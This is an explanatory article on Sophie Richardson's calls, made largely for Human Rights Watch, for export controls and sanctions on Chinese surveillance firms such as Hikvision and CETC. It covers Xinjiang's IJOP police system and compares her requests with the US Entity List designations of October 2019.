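# Sophie Richardson's calls for export controls and sanctions on Chinese surveillance firms

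## Who is Sophie Richardson, and what could governments do about surveillance firms?

Sophie Richardson is a scholar of Chinese politics and a human rights advocate. She was China director of Human Rights Watch from 2006 to 2023. After a year as a visiting scholar at Stanford University, she became co-executive director of Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a coalition of Chinese and international groups, in January 2025. She first visited China in August 1989 (Chinese Human Rights Defenders, 2025). She lived there or travelled there often until the Chinese government sanctioned her in July 2021.

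Richardson has testified before the Canadian Parliament, the European Parliament and both houses of the US Congress, usually for her employer, Human Rights Watch. From 2017 she asked governments to stop sales of technology that equips Chinese police surveillance, above all in Xinjiang, the north-western region where the authorities have detained Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Turkic Muslims en masse. She also called for sanctions on the officials and companies responsible. The findings she presented to two Senate subcommittees in *Testimony of Dr. Sophie Richardson* (Richardson, 2021) were a team's work. Maya Wang, the organisation's senior China researcher, researched and wrote its main report on Xinjiang's police software, and Richardson edited it.

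### What Human Rights Watch found in Xinjiang

In 2014 the Chinese government began what it calls a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in Xinjiang. By 2019, according to estimates Human Rights Watch considered credible, officials were holding up to one million people in "political education" camps without charge or trial. The authorities also took DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. They feed much of what they collect about people's daily lives into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that combines data on residents and flags people for investigation or detention.

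Human Rights Watch's February 2018 release, *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region*, gave the organisation's first account of IJOP, drawn from procurement notices, official reports and interviews. IJOP takes data from street cameras, "wifi sniffers" that pick up the identifying addresses of phones and laptops, and checkpoints that read number plates and identity cards. It also uses existing records of people's health, banking, vehicles and family planning. Officials collect the rest on home visits. A businessman from Urumqi, the regional capital, shared a form he had to fill in for IJOP in 2017, with questions about how many times a day he prayed and whether he had travelled to any of 26 "sensitive" countries.

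IJOP links this material to each person's national identity number and checks it for irregularities. Much of its logic seems simple. It alerts an officer when someone other than a car's registered owner buys petrol for it, when a household uses more electricity than "normal", when a phone drops off the network, or when someone stays abroad "too long". It can also alert an officer when a person's relative has just opened a phone account.

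Officials receive alerts as tasks and are supposed to act on them the same day. They visit the person or the family, ask set questions, and sometimes search the phone. They then report whether the police should investigate further. For people the system picks out at checkpoints, the app's code contains three possible instructions: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately.

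Officials then decide whom to detain by weighing the IJOP data alongside other information, such as a person's conduct at political study meetings, and send some people to the camps. Neither prosecutors nor courts appear to take part. Richardson told the Senate that IJOP "determines who should be rounded up by police", which gives the software a larger role than her organisation's detailed research does.

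### The app and the Aksu list

Most of the detail about what triggers an alert comes from Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019. The organisation had obtained a November 2017 version of the mobile app that officers use to communicate with IJOP. It hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app and examine its code and design. The team rebuilt many of the app's screens and read the source code for others that would not load. A person who knew the app from Xinjiang recognised the screenshots.

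The app's code contained a menu of 36 "person types" for special attention and a list of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. Officers had to record details down to a person's height in centimetres and the colour of their car. Most of the behaviour the app marked as suspicious was lawful, and most of the criteria did not mention religion or ethnicity. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks.

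This is strong evidence of what the police told officers to look for. It is much weaker evidence of how the central system reaches its results, because the researchers had no password and never connected to IJOP's servers. Human Rights Watch called the central system largely a black box and could not tell whether it used big-data algorithms. The organisation also corrected its initial finding that the app used facial recognition from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. After Megvii objected, Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Face++ code in the app did not work.

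Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) drew on a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The spreadsheet came closer than an app's code could to showing what happened to the people the app flagged. Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service had received the file from an anonymous source in Xinjiang. It listed each person's detention date and the reason for detention, usually in a sentence or two. One woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, was listed for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When researchers called the number, her sister answered.

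Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about a tenth of the cases, but alleged no act of violence in any of them. In other cases, they cited studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone, or being "born after the 1980s".

Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on the anonymous spreadsheet as close relatives, and two outside experts judged it authentic. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers in the file, researchers found 14 on the messaging service WeChat, and most of those accounts appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. A search for 20 of the names in China's incomplete database of court verdicts found nothing. Human Rights Watch withheld the exact location and some figures to protect the source, so outsiders cannot repeat all the checks. The phone call to Ms. T's sister is probably the hardest evidence to dismiss.

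An official who worked with IJOP told Human Rights Watch that local arrest quotas led police to detain drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and to call them extremists. The official added that tired officials later asked leading questions to clear the alerts quickly. On this account, the software supplied names and pretexts for a campaign that would have filled the camps anyway, though perhaps with different people.

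### CETC, Hikvision and Dahua

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned conglomerate and military contractor, has the most direct tie to IJOP. In March 2016 it announced a government contract for a big-data program that would predict terrorism from citizens' everyday behaviour. Procurement notices list a wholly owned CETC subsidiary as IJOP's supplier, and another company that CETC fully owned at the time developed the police app. Human Rights Watch wrote to the chairmen of CETC and the app developer but had received no reply by publication. In 2020 CETC did not respond to a question about a procurement document for another IJOP system, worth nearly $43 million, in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia.

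CETC is also the parent group of Hikvision, the world's largest maker of security equipment by sales. Hikvision began in 2001 as an offshoot of a CETC research institute and has traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange since 2010. Five state-owned bodies together hold over 40 percent of its shares, according to Nuzigum Setiwaldi (2023) in *Surveillance Tech Series*, a briefing for the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project. The company sells cameras, access controls and policing systems, and its *Guanlan AI Applications* (2026) promotes video products that run on Hikvision's own large AI models.

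In 2017 Hikvision signed contracts worth about $275 million with public security bureaus (police) in five parts of Xinjiang. The tender in one of them, Qaraqash County, required cameras around all 967 of the county's mosques. Leaked police files from Kashgar prefecture list a "Hikvision device" as the source of alerts about vehicles. Setiwaldi takes most of this from IPVM, a surveillance industry research company that has long criticized Hikvision. She also writes that Hikvision won a contract to equip IJOP itself. She cites two sources for that claim, but the 2018 Human Rights Watch release does not mention Hikvision, so the claim depends on an article in *Foreign Policy*.

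Hikvision denies "any inappropriate actions in Xinjiang" and has said that it does not know how customers use its products, particularly those sold by third parties. That answer does not cover contracts it signed itself, but Hikvision says it did not enter into those intending to harm human rights. Pierre-Richard Prosper, a lawyer the company hired to review the contracts, said on a leaked recording that he did not think Hikvision was responsible, but that it had missed warning signs in language about Uyghurs and mosques. IPVM's founder, John Honovich, dismissed the defence in The Record's *Dahua Hikvision out of security camera industry group*, pointing to Hikvision's direct contracts to build and operate the systems. The two sides disagree mainly about what Hikvision knew and intended, rather than whether the contracts existed.

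Dahua is Hikvision's largest rival and had about half of Hikvision's sales in 2021. It describes itself as a publicly traded corporation, but state-owned companies have bought its shares and it has received government subsidies, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series* briefing on the company. The briefing also says that Dahua supplied and directly operated surveillance systems in Xinjiang. Dahua and Hikvision won projects there worth a combined total of more than $1 billion in 2016 and 2017. In December 2024, Reuters' *China’s Dahua Technology to exit projects in Xinjiang* reported that Dahua was leaving five of them, weeks after Hikvision left its own five contracts. Dahua gave no reason. Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang* names the local subsidiaries that held Hikvision's contracts, including one for Qaraqash.

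### Two legal tools

Governments outside China cannot order these companies to stop working for the police, but they can restrict what their own citizens sell to the companies or cut off the companies' access to money. The United States has a separate legal tool for each.

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties that can receive goods covered by US export rules only under a licence. It is a form of export control, which requires government permission before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Under the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that administers the list, the committee can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

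To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Protecting human rights counts as a foreign policy interest, an interpretation Commerce wrote into the regulation in March 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) made clear when it introduced the test that the conduct does not have to involve American goods. The committee can therefore list a camera maker over its police contracts even if the company has never bought an American part.

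The US Treasury can impose Global Magnitsky sanctions under a 2016 act of Congress and Executive Order 13818 of December 2017. After consulting the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, the Treasury Secretary may sanction a foreign person or organisation that is responsible for, complicit in or engaged in serious human rights abuse. The order also covers anyone who has given material or technological support to such abuse, which is the wording that would most easily fit a surveillance supplier. The Treasury adds the target to its list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List), which freezes any assets within US jurisdiction and bars US persons from dealing with the target. Individuals on the list also lose the right to enter the country.

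Treasury sanctions automatically cover a company if sanctioned parties together own at least half of it. If CETC's share of Hikvision is below half, as Setiwaldi's figure suggests, an SDN listing of CETC alone would not cover Hikvision. Commerce adopted a similar ownership rule for the Entity List in September 2025 and suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027. For now, Commerce generally has to list a subsidiary separately, as it did with five Hikvision subsidiaries in March 2023.

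### One camera maker under both tools

Suppose a Chinese camera maker buys processors from an American chip company, takes payments in dollars, and sells cameras to a city in Brazil.

An Entity List entry requires the chip company to apply for a licence before it ships, even if it sells through a distributor, when the camera maker is the end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the government most commonly reviews such applications with a presumption of denial, although some entries cover only certain goods. The dollar payment can go through if it does not finance an unlicensed shipment. The bureau regards any transaction with a listed company as a "red flag" and recommends caution, but the licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers of goods subject to US export rules. Brazil's purchase is also lawful, because a listing does not prohibit buying from the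 listed company.

An SDN listing goes further. It bars the chip company from selling the camera maker anything without Treasury permission, including services and goods that export controls would have allowed. The dollar payment will probably fail even if neither the payer nor the camera maker is American, since most international dollar transfers pass through a US bank, which must freeze the money. The Brazilian city could still buy the cameras in its own currency if no American person or bank took part. But it would risk being sanctioned itself, because the Treasury can also sanction foreigners who materially support a listed company. Banks and insurers often refuse such business for that reason, even when it is legal.

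## What did Richardson ask governments to do, and why?

Richardson's first request concerned one police force and one kind of equipment. Within four years she was asking governments to restrict what Chinese surveillance companies could buy and to impose financial sanctions on them. She made these requests on behalf of Human Rights Watch, so they were also the organisation's positions.

### From one police force to whole companies

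In October 2017 Richardson briefed the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Police in Xinjiang were collecting DNA without a legal basis, and in 2016 their bureaus had bought systems for recording voice patterns. One local police station reported that its front-line officers had monthly quotas for collecting biometrics. In her *Briefing on Uyghur Human Rights in China and Abroad* (2017), Richardson asked the United States to tighten its export control list and prohibit any transfer of technology that enabled the Xinjiang police to collect Uyghurs' biometrics. This was one of seven recommendations, and most of the others concerned detainees, refugees and diplomacy. She named no company and did not ask for sanctions.

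In September 2018, Human Rights Watch asked governments to impose targeted sanctions on Chen Quanguo, Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary, and other senior officials responsible for the crackdown there. It made the request as an organisation, in the release accompanying a 117-page report for which it had interviewed 58 former residents of the region. It reasoned that Beijing did not expect to face significant political consequences for the crackdown. Richardson's own comments in the release did not name Chen. She called the crackdown a test of whether the United Nations and concerned governments would "sanction an increasingly powerful China".

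She made both requests together in June 2019, when she testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In her written statement, *Rule by Fear* (Richardson, 2019), she asked for export controls to deny the Chinese government, and Chinese companies enabling its abuses, access to technologies used to violate basic rights. She wanted the United States to add companies to its existing control lists. She asked for Global Magnitsky sanctions only against "individuals linked to serious violations of human rights", which would subject officials to asset freezes and entry bans.

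Richardson's spoken requests were less specific. According to the hearing record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Rule by Fear* (2020), she asked for Magnitsky sanctions without saying who should be sanctioned. She also encouraged senators to consider "end-user bans" but did not explain the term, which usually means barring sales to a particular customer, whatever the product.

That December, Richardson told a House subcommittee that Magnitsky sanctions were appropriate for "multiple China situations". The Commerce Department had put Xinjiang's regional public security bureau on the Entity List two months earlier. According to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Authoritarianism with Chinese Characteristics* (2020), Richardson encouraged scrutiny of CETC as well, because it had built IJOP.

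In June 2021, Richardson explicitly extended her calls for Magnitsky sanctions to companies. In *Atrocities in Xinjiang* (Richardson, 2021), she asked Congress to work with the Biden administration on "escalating actions against Chinese companies" that contributed to abuses in Xinjiang, including under the Magnitsky Act. She also wanted the United States and its allies to coordinate sanctions on Chen, technology firms that played a role in repression, and state agencies, including Xinjiang's police. Allies could join to the extent that their sanctions laws resembled the one behind the SDN List.

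Richardson did not explain why she had extended the Magnitsky request to companies. Human Rights Watch had recently concluded that the Chinese authorities were committing crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, which made stronger measures easier to justify. The United States had already used the Entity List against surveillance firms. Being on that list does not freeze a company's bank accounts, so a Magnitsky designation was the obvious next step for anyone who wanted to escalate.

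### Which companies did she name?

In her June 2019 testimony, Richardson named the Chinese companies Hikvision, CETC, iFlytek and ZTE. iFlytek makes voice recognition software and was helping the Ministry of Public Security build a national database of voice patterns. ZTE, a telecoms manufacturer, had sold surveillance technology to the Ethiopian government, which used it to monitor political opponents. Richardson described what the four companies did but did not ask the government to list any of them by name.

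Richardson mentioned iFlytek and Hikvision again in October 2019, in an interview for The World's *US blacklists Chinese tech companies accused of Uighur human rights violations*. In her 2021 testimony, she named CETC and iFlytek, neither of which had answered her organisation's letters. The organisation had asked iFlytek in 2017 about its sale of voice pattern systems to the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau.

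Richardson did not name Dahua in any of these statements. IPVM's *PRC Sanctions Human Rights Watch China Director* quotes her and mentions Dahua, but the reference to Dahua is IPVM's. By contrast, the Uyghur Human Rights Project singled out Hikvision and Dahua in *Hikvision and Dahua Facilitating Genocidal Crimes in East Turkistan* (2023), asking governments to ban exports of surveillance components, public purchases of surveillance systems and investment in the two companies. Richardson probably omitted Dahua because of what Human Rights Watch had investigated, as her examples came mostly from its own work on IJOP, voice recognition and DNA. The omission is weak evidence of how she judged Dahua.

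### Handcuffs and DNA sequencers

Richardson mainly argued that US law restricted the wrong exports. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the United States limited exports to China of "equipment or instruments related to crime control and detection". In her June 2019 testimony, she said these rules prevented an American company from selling handcuffs to the Chinese police but allowed it to sell them DNA sequencers. She added that business interests had eroded the sanctions over the years and that police technology had advanced.

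She told the House in December 2019 that this approach should be replaced, and praised a bill that would base export controls on "the potential threats to human rights rather than a specific technology" or company. With a list of products, officials have to foresee which ones the police will misuse, and a list of companies works only once officials have identified the right buyers. Under a rule based on risk, they would consider what a buyer was likely to do with the goods, so they could approve a sequencer for a cancer laboratory in Shanghai and refuse the same machine to the police in Urumqi.

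Her example was Thermo Fisher Scientific, a laboratory equipment maker in Massachusetts. Human Rights Watch had found procurement documents showing that the company sold DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau. When Human Rights Watch wrote to Thermo Fisher in June 2017, the company replied without answering its questions, and it did not reply to a second letter in August.

Biometric Update's *U.S. Senator expresses concerns to Thermo Fisher Scientific over DNA sequencer sales* reported that Senator Marco Rubio then wrote to the company's chief executive, citing the organisation's findings. Rubio and others also asked the Commerce Department to ban American companies from selling technology to China for surveillance and tracking, according to a New York Times report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

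In February 2019, as the Times was publishing its investigation, Thermo Fisher announced that it would stop selling human identification technology in Xinjiang, citing "fact-specific assessments". It had taken more than a year of questions from campaigners, politicians and reporters to bring about this decision, which covered only one type of product in one region. Such sales were still legal when Richardson testified four months later.

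Richardson welcomed Thermo Fisher's decision as an important step. In a 2019 Human Rights Watch dispatch, *Thermo Fisher's Necessary, But Insufficient, Step in China*, she asked about sales to police elsewhere in China, where abusive DNA collection also took place, and asked what the company would do to prevent similar sales in future.

Her first question got a partial answer five years later, in January 2024, when Thermo Fisher said it would stop selling the technology to police in Tibet, according to an opinion piece by Wang and Moreau (2024). Maya Wang, then acting China director at Human Rights Watch, praised the decision but said "This is not enough" (*A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet*, Fortune, 2024). An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that the company was still marketing DNA kits to the Chinese police on its website in August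 2025, describing them as designed for the Chinese population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans".

### Could officials enforce a rule based on risk?

Hospitals and universities buy DNA sequencers for ordinary work, whereas few people outside policing need handcuffs. Police and civilian uses are especially hard to separate in Xinjiang, because officials there took many of their DNA samples through a free medical programme called "Physicals for All". An American official who approved the export of a sequencer to a local health bureau might unknowingly have helped supply the police database.

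Checking on a sale afterwards would also be difficult. Richardson told the Senate in 2021 that inspectors could not visit facilities in Xinjiang unannounced or speak to workers without fear of reprisals. She was talking about forced labour in supply chains, but an exporter trying to find out who was using its machines would face the same obstacles. Officials required to judge each sale would need information that outsiders mostly cannot get.

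Resale is a further problem. In June 2021 the New York Times reported that Xinjiang's police were still buying American DNA equipment. According to Mind Matters (2021), Richardson repeated the handcuffs argument to the newspaper and extended it to facial recognition software and data-sifting algorithms. Her description fitted most of China's police forces, but it fitted the Xinjiang bureau less well, because the bureau had been on the Entity List since October 2019 and American suppliers already needed a licence to ship goods to it. Better enforcement of that rule would have done more in Xinjiang than a broader law.

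Chinese buyers have also evaded export controls on computer chips. In 2024, C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, and the New York Times identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese entities that were buying restricted Nvidia chips despite the October 2022 controls. Mishel Kondi of C4ADS later mapped surveillance purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) describes procurement networks built to evade sanctions and export controls.

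Some technology can be transferred without being physically shipped. The Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, argued that existing controls had failed to deal with cloud computing, digital services and the transfer of know-how.

Controls can still be useful. Biometric Update reported in 2019 that Chinese officials had said Thermo Fisher's technology had no domestic substitute. Forensic DNA work uses up chemical kits, so a manufacturer that cannot recover a machine can stop supplying the kits. Yves Moreau, a professor of bioinformatics at the University of Leuven, told Mind Matters that Thermo Fisher and Promega, another supplier, could control the flow of their human identification products.

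The Associated Press found that the flow of American technology to China's surveillance system slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage and sanctions. By then, Chinese companies had a foundation to build on and in some cases had replaced the American products. Controls would therefore have been most effective around 2017, when Richardson made her first request.

Her argument is stronger on what the law should cover than on how officials could apply it. A presumption against sales to Chinese police, and against sales of sensitive equipment to anyone in Xinjiang, would avoid many of the difficulties of judging each case. Richardson supported a similar presumption for imports in 2021, when she backed a bill to treat goods from Xinjiang as products of forced labour unless the importer could show otherwise.

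### The bills she supported

At a hearing in December 2019, Richardson praised the House version of the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act. Representative Brad Sherman, who wrote the amended text, told the hearing that it required the Commerce Department to stop exports to China of US technology that could be used to repress Uyghurs. It also required the president to impose Magnitsky sanctions on the officials responsible. Richardson said the export clause covered re-exports and transfers within China as well as direct sales. This would have given the government a legal basis to act against resale, but no means of detecting it.

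The Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act of 2020, which President Trump signed that June, provides for sanctions and requires reports to Congress, but it omits the House's export controls on surveillance technology.

In June 2021 Richardson urged Congress to pass another bill, the SPEECH Act of 2021, which she said "aspires to expand export controls" over technology that can be used to violate human rights. Congress did not enact it and left the rules on sales to Chinese police largely to the Commerce Department. It did pass the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a bill on imports from Xinjiang that she had recommended at the same time.

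The department's March 2023 change to the Entity List test brought it closer to her position, but officials still have to identify each buyer first, the limitation she had wanted Congress to remove.

Chen (2024) offered a general explanation for such slow progress. In *Countering China's Techno-Authoritarianism, Transnational Repression, and Malign Political Influence*, written for the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, Chen said that security, economic and other priorities continued to sideline human rights in US policy towards China.

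In September 2025, members of both parties were still urging Congress to strengthen the export laws, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The newspaper also described a campaigner named Yang, whose mother and sister had just been sentenced to prison in China. She was collecting signatures for a ban on American sales to police anywhere in China. Richardson had requested a narrower version, for Xinjiang, eight years earlier.

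### What she asked of companies, and a warning about nationality

Richardson also wanted companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out whether their business causes or contributes to abuses, preventing the harm and reporting on it. In her dispatch on Thermo Fisher, she told firms in China to assess their customers immediately, "even if that might mean not doing business with Chinese authorities at all". She warned that the authorities might use technology to commit serious abuses. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which advises Congress and the president, quoted that warning in *Business and Human Rights* (2020).

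She made this demand stronger over time, much as she did her call for sanctions. In June 2019 she said the United States should encourage companies and universities to adopt due diligence policies. By December she wanted Congress to press every American company with a presence in Tibet or Xinjiang to publish its strategy. In 2021 she asked for legally binding requirements.

By then she had also concluded that foreign firms sourcing from Xinjiang could not do effective due diligence. Some companies had sent only Chinese-speaking inspectors to factories with Uyghur-speaking workers. At least five auditing firms announced in 2020 that they would stop inspecting supply chains in the region.

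Richardson's proposal addressed the apparent contradiction between the two positions by having the law set out how companies should withdraw responsibly when they could not carry out proper checks. A binding duty to carry out those checks would in practice have required many firms in Xinjiang to leave. Human Rights Watch had briefed dozens of banks, investors and manufacturers that year, and few had said they were willing to do so.

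Richardson warned against extending suspicion of the Chinese state to Chinese people. In June 2019 she told the Senate that efforts to limit Beijing's influence in the United States should protect people who came from China to exercise their rights. She said policymakers should not restrict them or make assumptions about them because of their nationality or ethnic background, and that the country had made this mistake before. That December she urged the House to stay open to Chinese students and scholars, and to see their wish to come as an opportunity for solidarity rather than only a security issue. Her proposed controls were likewise based on what an agency, company or official had done.

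### Since 2023

Richardson has said less about technology sales since leaving Human Rights Watch. In December 2023 she testified to a House committee about Beijing's harassment of critics abroad. In *CCP Transnational Repression* (Richardson, 2023), she asked for more prosecutions, better support for victims and stronger diplomacy, but made no request about exports.

In *Prioritizing Human Rights in United States Policy toward China*, a later memo for the new Trump administration, Enos, Wear and Richardson asked the government to restore the Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science to the Entity List. They wrote that the institute had not changed the conduct that led to its original listing. They also asked Congress to consider secondary sanctions on people and companies that help the Chinese authorities commit abuses. A group that included more than a dozen other organisations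 produced the memo together, so its proposals are not Richardson's alone.

Neither text mentions AI chips, and Richardson does not appear to have made a public request about them. Others have taken up the issue, mostly on security grounds. In July 2025, 20 former US officials and security experts criticised a deal that allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China, arguing that the technology would reach the Chinese military and intelligence services no matter who bought it. Nvidia told the AP that it did not work with police in China and had not designed the H20 for police surveillance. In 2022 it had said that two Chinese surveillance firms, Watrix and GEOAI, used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that identify people by their walk, but it told the AP that those relationships had ended.

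## How did her calls relate to the Entity List designations of October 2019?

Four months after Richardson's Senate testimony, the Commerce Department did part of what she had asked for. On 7 October 2019 it announced it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List: 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies. The rule took effect two days later. Richardson welcomed the decision, but her testimony cannot have started the process, because Commerce officials had been considering the police listings since at least July 2018.

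### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed Xinjiang's regional public security bureau, 18 bureaus under it, and the Xinjiang Police College. It also listed eight companies: Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek, the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the data forensics company Xiamen Meiya Pico, and Yixin Science and Technology.

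The interagency committee that runs the Entity List found that the police were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the companies were "enabling" those activities. It linked all 28 entities to human rights abuses in China's campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

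The bureau did not publish separate findings on each company, so outsiders had to work out from press reports what each had done. Amy Lehr and Mariefaye Bechrakis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collected these reports in *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*. Some were fairly specific. iFlytek had reportedly supplied voiceprint technology to police bureaus in Xinjiang, and Chinese police had reportedly used an app linked to Meiya Pico to copy data from people's phones during street checks.

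The case for other designations was shakier. The accusation against Megvii, which concerned its Face++ software, closely resembles the finding about the IJOP app that Human Rights Watch had to correct. Lehr and Bechrakis described Yixin as a supplier of nanofabrication equipment, but one of the aliases in the rule is "Ecguard", which sounds more like a security business. The committee may have had better evidence, but it did not publish any.

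From 9 October, suppliers needed a licence for anything covered by US export rules if one of the 28 listed organisations was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. None of the usual licence exceptions applied. Officials would refuse applications by default, but would judge a few categories case by case, mainly equipment for detecting explosives and for protecting people against chemical, biological or radiological hazards. Suppliers could still ship goods that were already on their way to a port.

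The rule most affected goods that the United States had not previously controlled. At a July 2018 hearing, recorded in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Surveillance, Suppression, and Mass Detention* (2019), Anthony Christino, a division director at the bureau, said the government did not control DNA sequencers because they had many uses in science and medicine. After the listing, an American company needed a licence to sell a sequencer to the police in Urumqi, and officials would probably refuse it. The listing did not affect sales to the police in Guangzhou, or to a hospital in Urumqi that was not buying for the police.

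### Why was this a new use of the list?

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) thought this was the first time the bureau had used the list against companies accused of human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve items under US export rules. This meant the government did not have to show that Hikvision had misused an American chip. CSIS emphasised that, in justifying the decision, the United States had for the first time explicitly treated human rights as a foreign policy interest that could support a listing.

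None of this required a new law, because the test the bureau had introduced in 2008 was already broad and the regulation's examples of harmful conduct were only illustrations. Christino had also told the commission in 2018 that human rights violations were "a concern with regard to U.S. foreign policy", so the department had accepted the legal argument more than a year before it acted.

### How closely did it match her request?

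The table compares the October measures with Richardson's June 2019 requests. Those requests come from her written testimony, except for the end-user bans, which she raised orally.

| Richardson's request, June 2019 | US action, October 2019 |
|---|---|
| Deny the Chinese government technologies used to violate basic rights | Licence requirement for 20 police bodies in Xinjiang, but none elsewhere |
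| Add companies that enable abuses to control lists | Eight companies listed, including Hikvision and iFlytek, but not CETC or ZTE |
| Consider end-user bans | Licence requirement for all items under US export rules, with refusal presumed for most |
| Impose Global Magnitsky sanctions on individuals | None, though the State Department announced visa restrictions on officials |
| Encourage companies and universities to adopt due diligence policies | Not addressed |

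The police listings went further than her June testimony, in which she did not ask the government to list Xinjiang's police by name. They were closer to her October 2017 request to stop the same force from obtaining technology for collecting biometrics, but the 2019 rule applied to the force's purchases of any item under US export rules, whatever its use.

CETC was the most striking omission because it was more directly tied to IJOP than most of the listed companies. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a law firm's alert to clients, described the eight companies as private-sector entities. But two CETC subsidiaries held 41.88 percent of Hikvision, according to *Business and Human Rights*. Listing Hikvision did not add to any existing restrictions on sales to CETC, its parent group.

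The government also did not adopt the general rule based on human rights risks that Richardson would praise in December. Christino had explained in 2018 why his department was concentrating on buyers. Before controlling sequencers throughout China, it would have to determine that the controls would work without harming legitimate American business. It would also have to deal with buyers who diverted lawful purchases to the police. Senator Marco Rubio, who chaired the hearing, replied that restrictions on particular buyers were "easy to evade", because the Communist Party could have any buyer pass the goods on. Diversion is a problem for both approaches, but exporters can at least easily check a list of police bureaus.

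Christino's testimony also weakens Richardson's argument about handcuffs. He said the United States already controlled exports of fingerprint analysers and voiceprint identification systems, and that in 2017 it had refused an application to export voiceprint software to China. Richardson was right about DNA sequencers, but the older rules covered more modern police technology than her example implied.

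### How did Richardson, Beijing and Hikvision respond?

Richardson told The World that it was "very unusual" for a government to list an entire region's police force, and called the listing an indictment of the force's role in human rights violations. She could not think of another administration that had taken such a stand. She now wanted the United States to press China to close the camps and let separated families resume contact.

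She also said the government wanted to make sure Americans were not selling the police "goods or services" or giving them any assistance that could enable abuses. The rule was narrower, covering goods, software and technology but not services in general.

In Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* (2019), she called the listings a "significant move" and hoped they would persuade other governments that "measures like sanctions are necessary and appropriate". She used "sanctions" loosely, since the listings froze no assets.

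In December she told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that she was encouraged by the listing of the Xinjiang police in particular, and that additions to the list were "not small steps to take". But she objected to President Trump's praise of Xi Jinping because it let Chinese leaders choose which version of US policy to believe.

She also noted that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's main computer science laboratory still had a partnership with iFlytek. "I do not quite understand how that works now," she said. The partnership could probably continue because a listing does not itself prohibit joint research. The university would need a licence to transfer technology covered by the export rules, but those rules generally exclude research intended for open publication. Richardson asked Congress to examine such partnerships and foreign academics' work with Chinese police research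 institutes.

The Chinese government disputed the premise of the listings rather than the case against any one company. On 8 October Geng Shuang, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the decision interfered in China's internal affairs and demanded that the United States withdraw it. According to Radio Free Asia, he called the allegations of abuse "made-up pretexts" and said that policies in Xinjiang were meant to eradicate extremism and terrorism.

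Hikvision has defended its work in Xinjiang by saying that it did nothing inappropriate and intended no harm. This is a weak response to an Entity List decision, because the committee did not have to prove what the company knew or intended.

### Did her advocacy cause the listings?

The best evidence of influence concerns the police, and it points to her organisation's research more than to her own requests. In May 2018 Rubio and Representative Chris Smith, who led the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross. In their letter, published in the commission's *Chairs Ask Commerce Secretary Ross About Sale of Surveillance Technology* (2018), they credited Human Rights Watch and other organisations with identifying Thermo Fisher's sales of DNA sequencers to Chinese police. Rubio and Smith asked whether officials were discussing restrictions on Xinjiang's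 public security authorities as end users.

At the hearing that July, Christino said his department was reviewing whether to list the public security bureaus "as a result of the information raised to us by this commission". Kelley Currie, a US ambassador at the United Nations, cited Human Rights Watch's finding that officials had collected DNA deceptively through a health campaign. So the organisation's work reached Congress, and Congress prompted the review. But Christino did not mention Human Rights Watch, and the commission had other sources. It also heard from Gulchehra Hoja, a Radio Free Asia journalist, Rian Thum, a professor at Loyola University New Orleans, and Jessica Batke, an editor at ChinaFile, but not from Richardson.

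On 12 September 2018, almost nine months before Richardson's Senate testimony, Rubio and Smith asked Ross to add government and state security bodies in Xinjiang to the Entity List, along with businesses profiting from the region's security spending. Their letter, in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chairs Urge Commerce Secretary to Expand U.S. "Entity List"* (2018), was closer to the October 2019 rule than anything Richardson requested.

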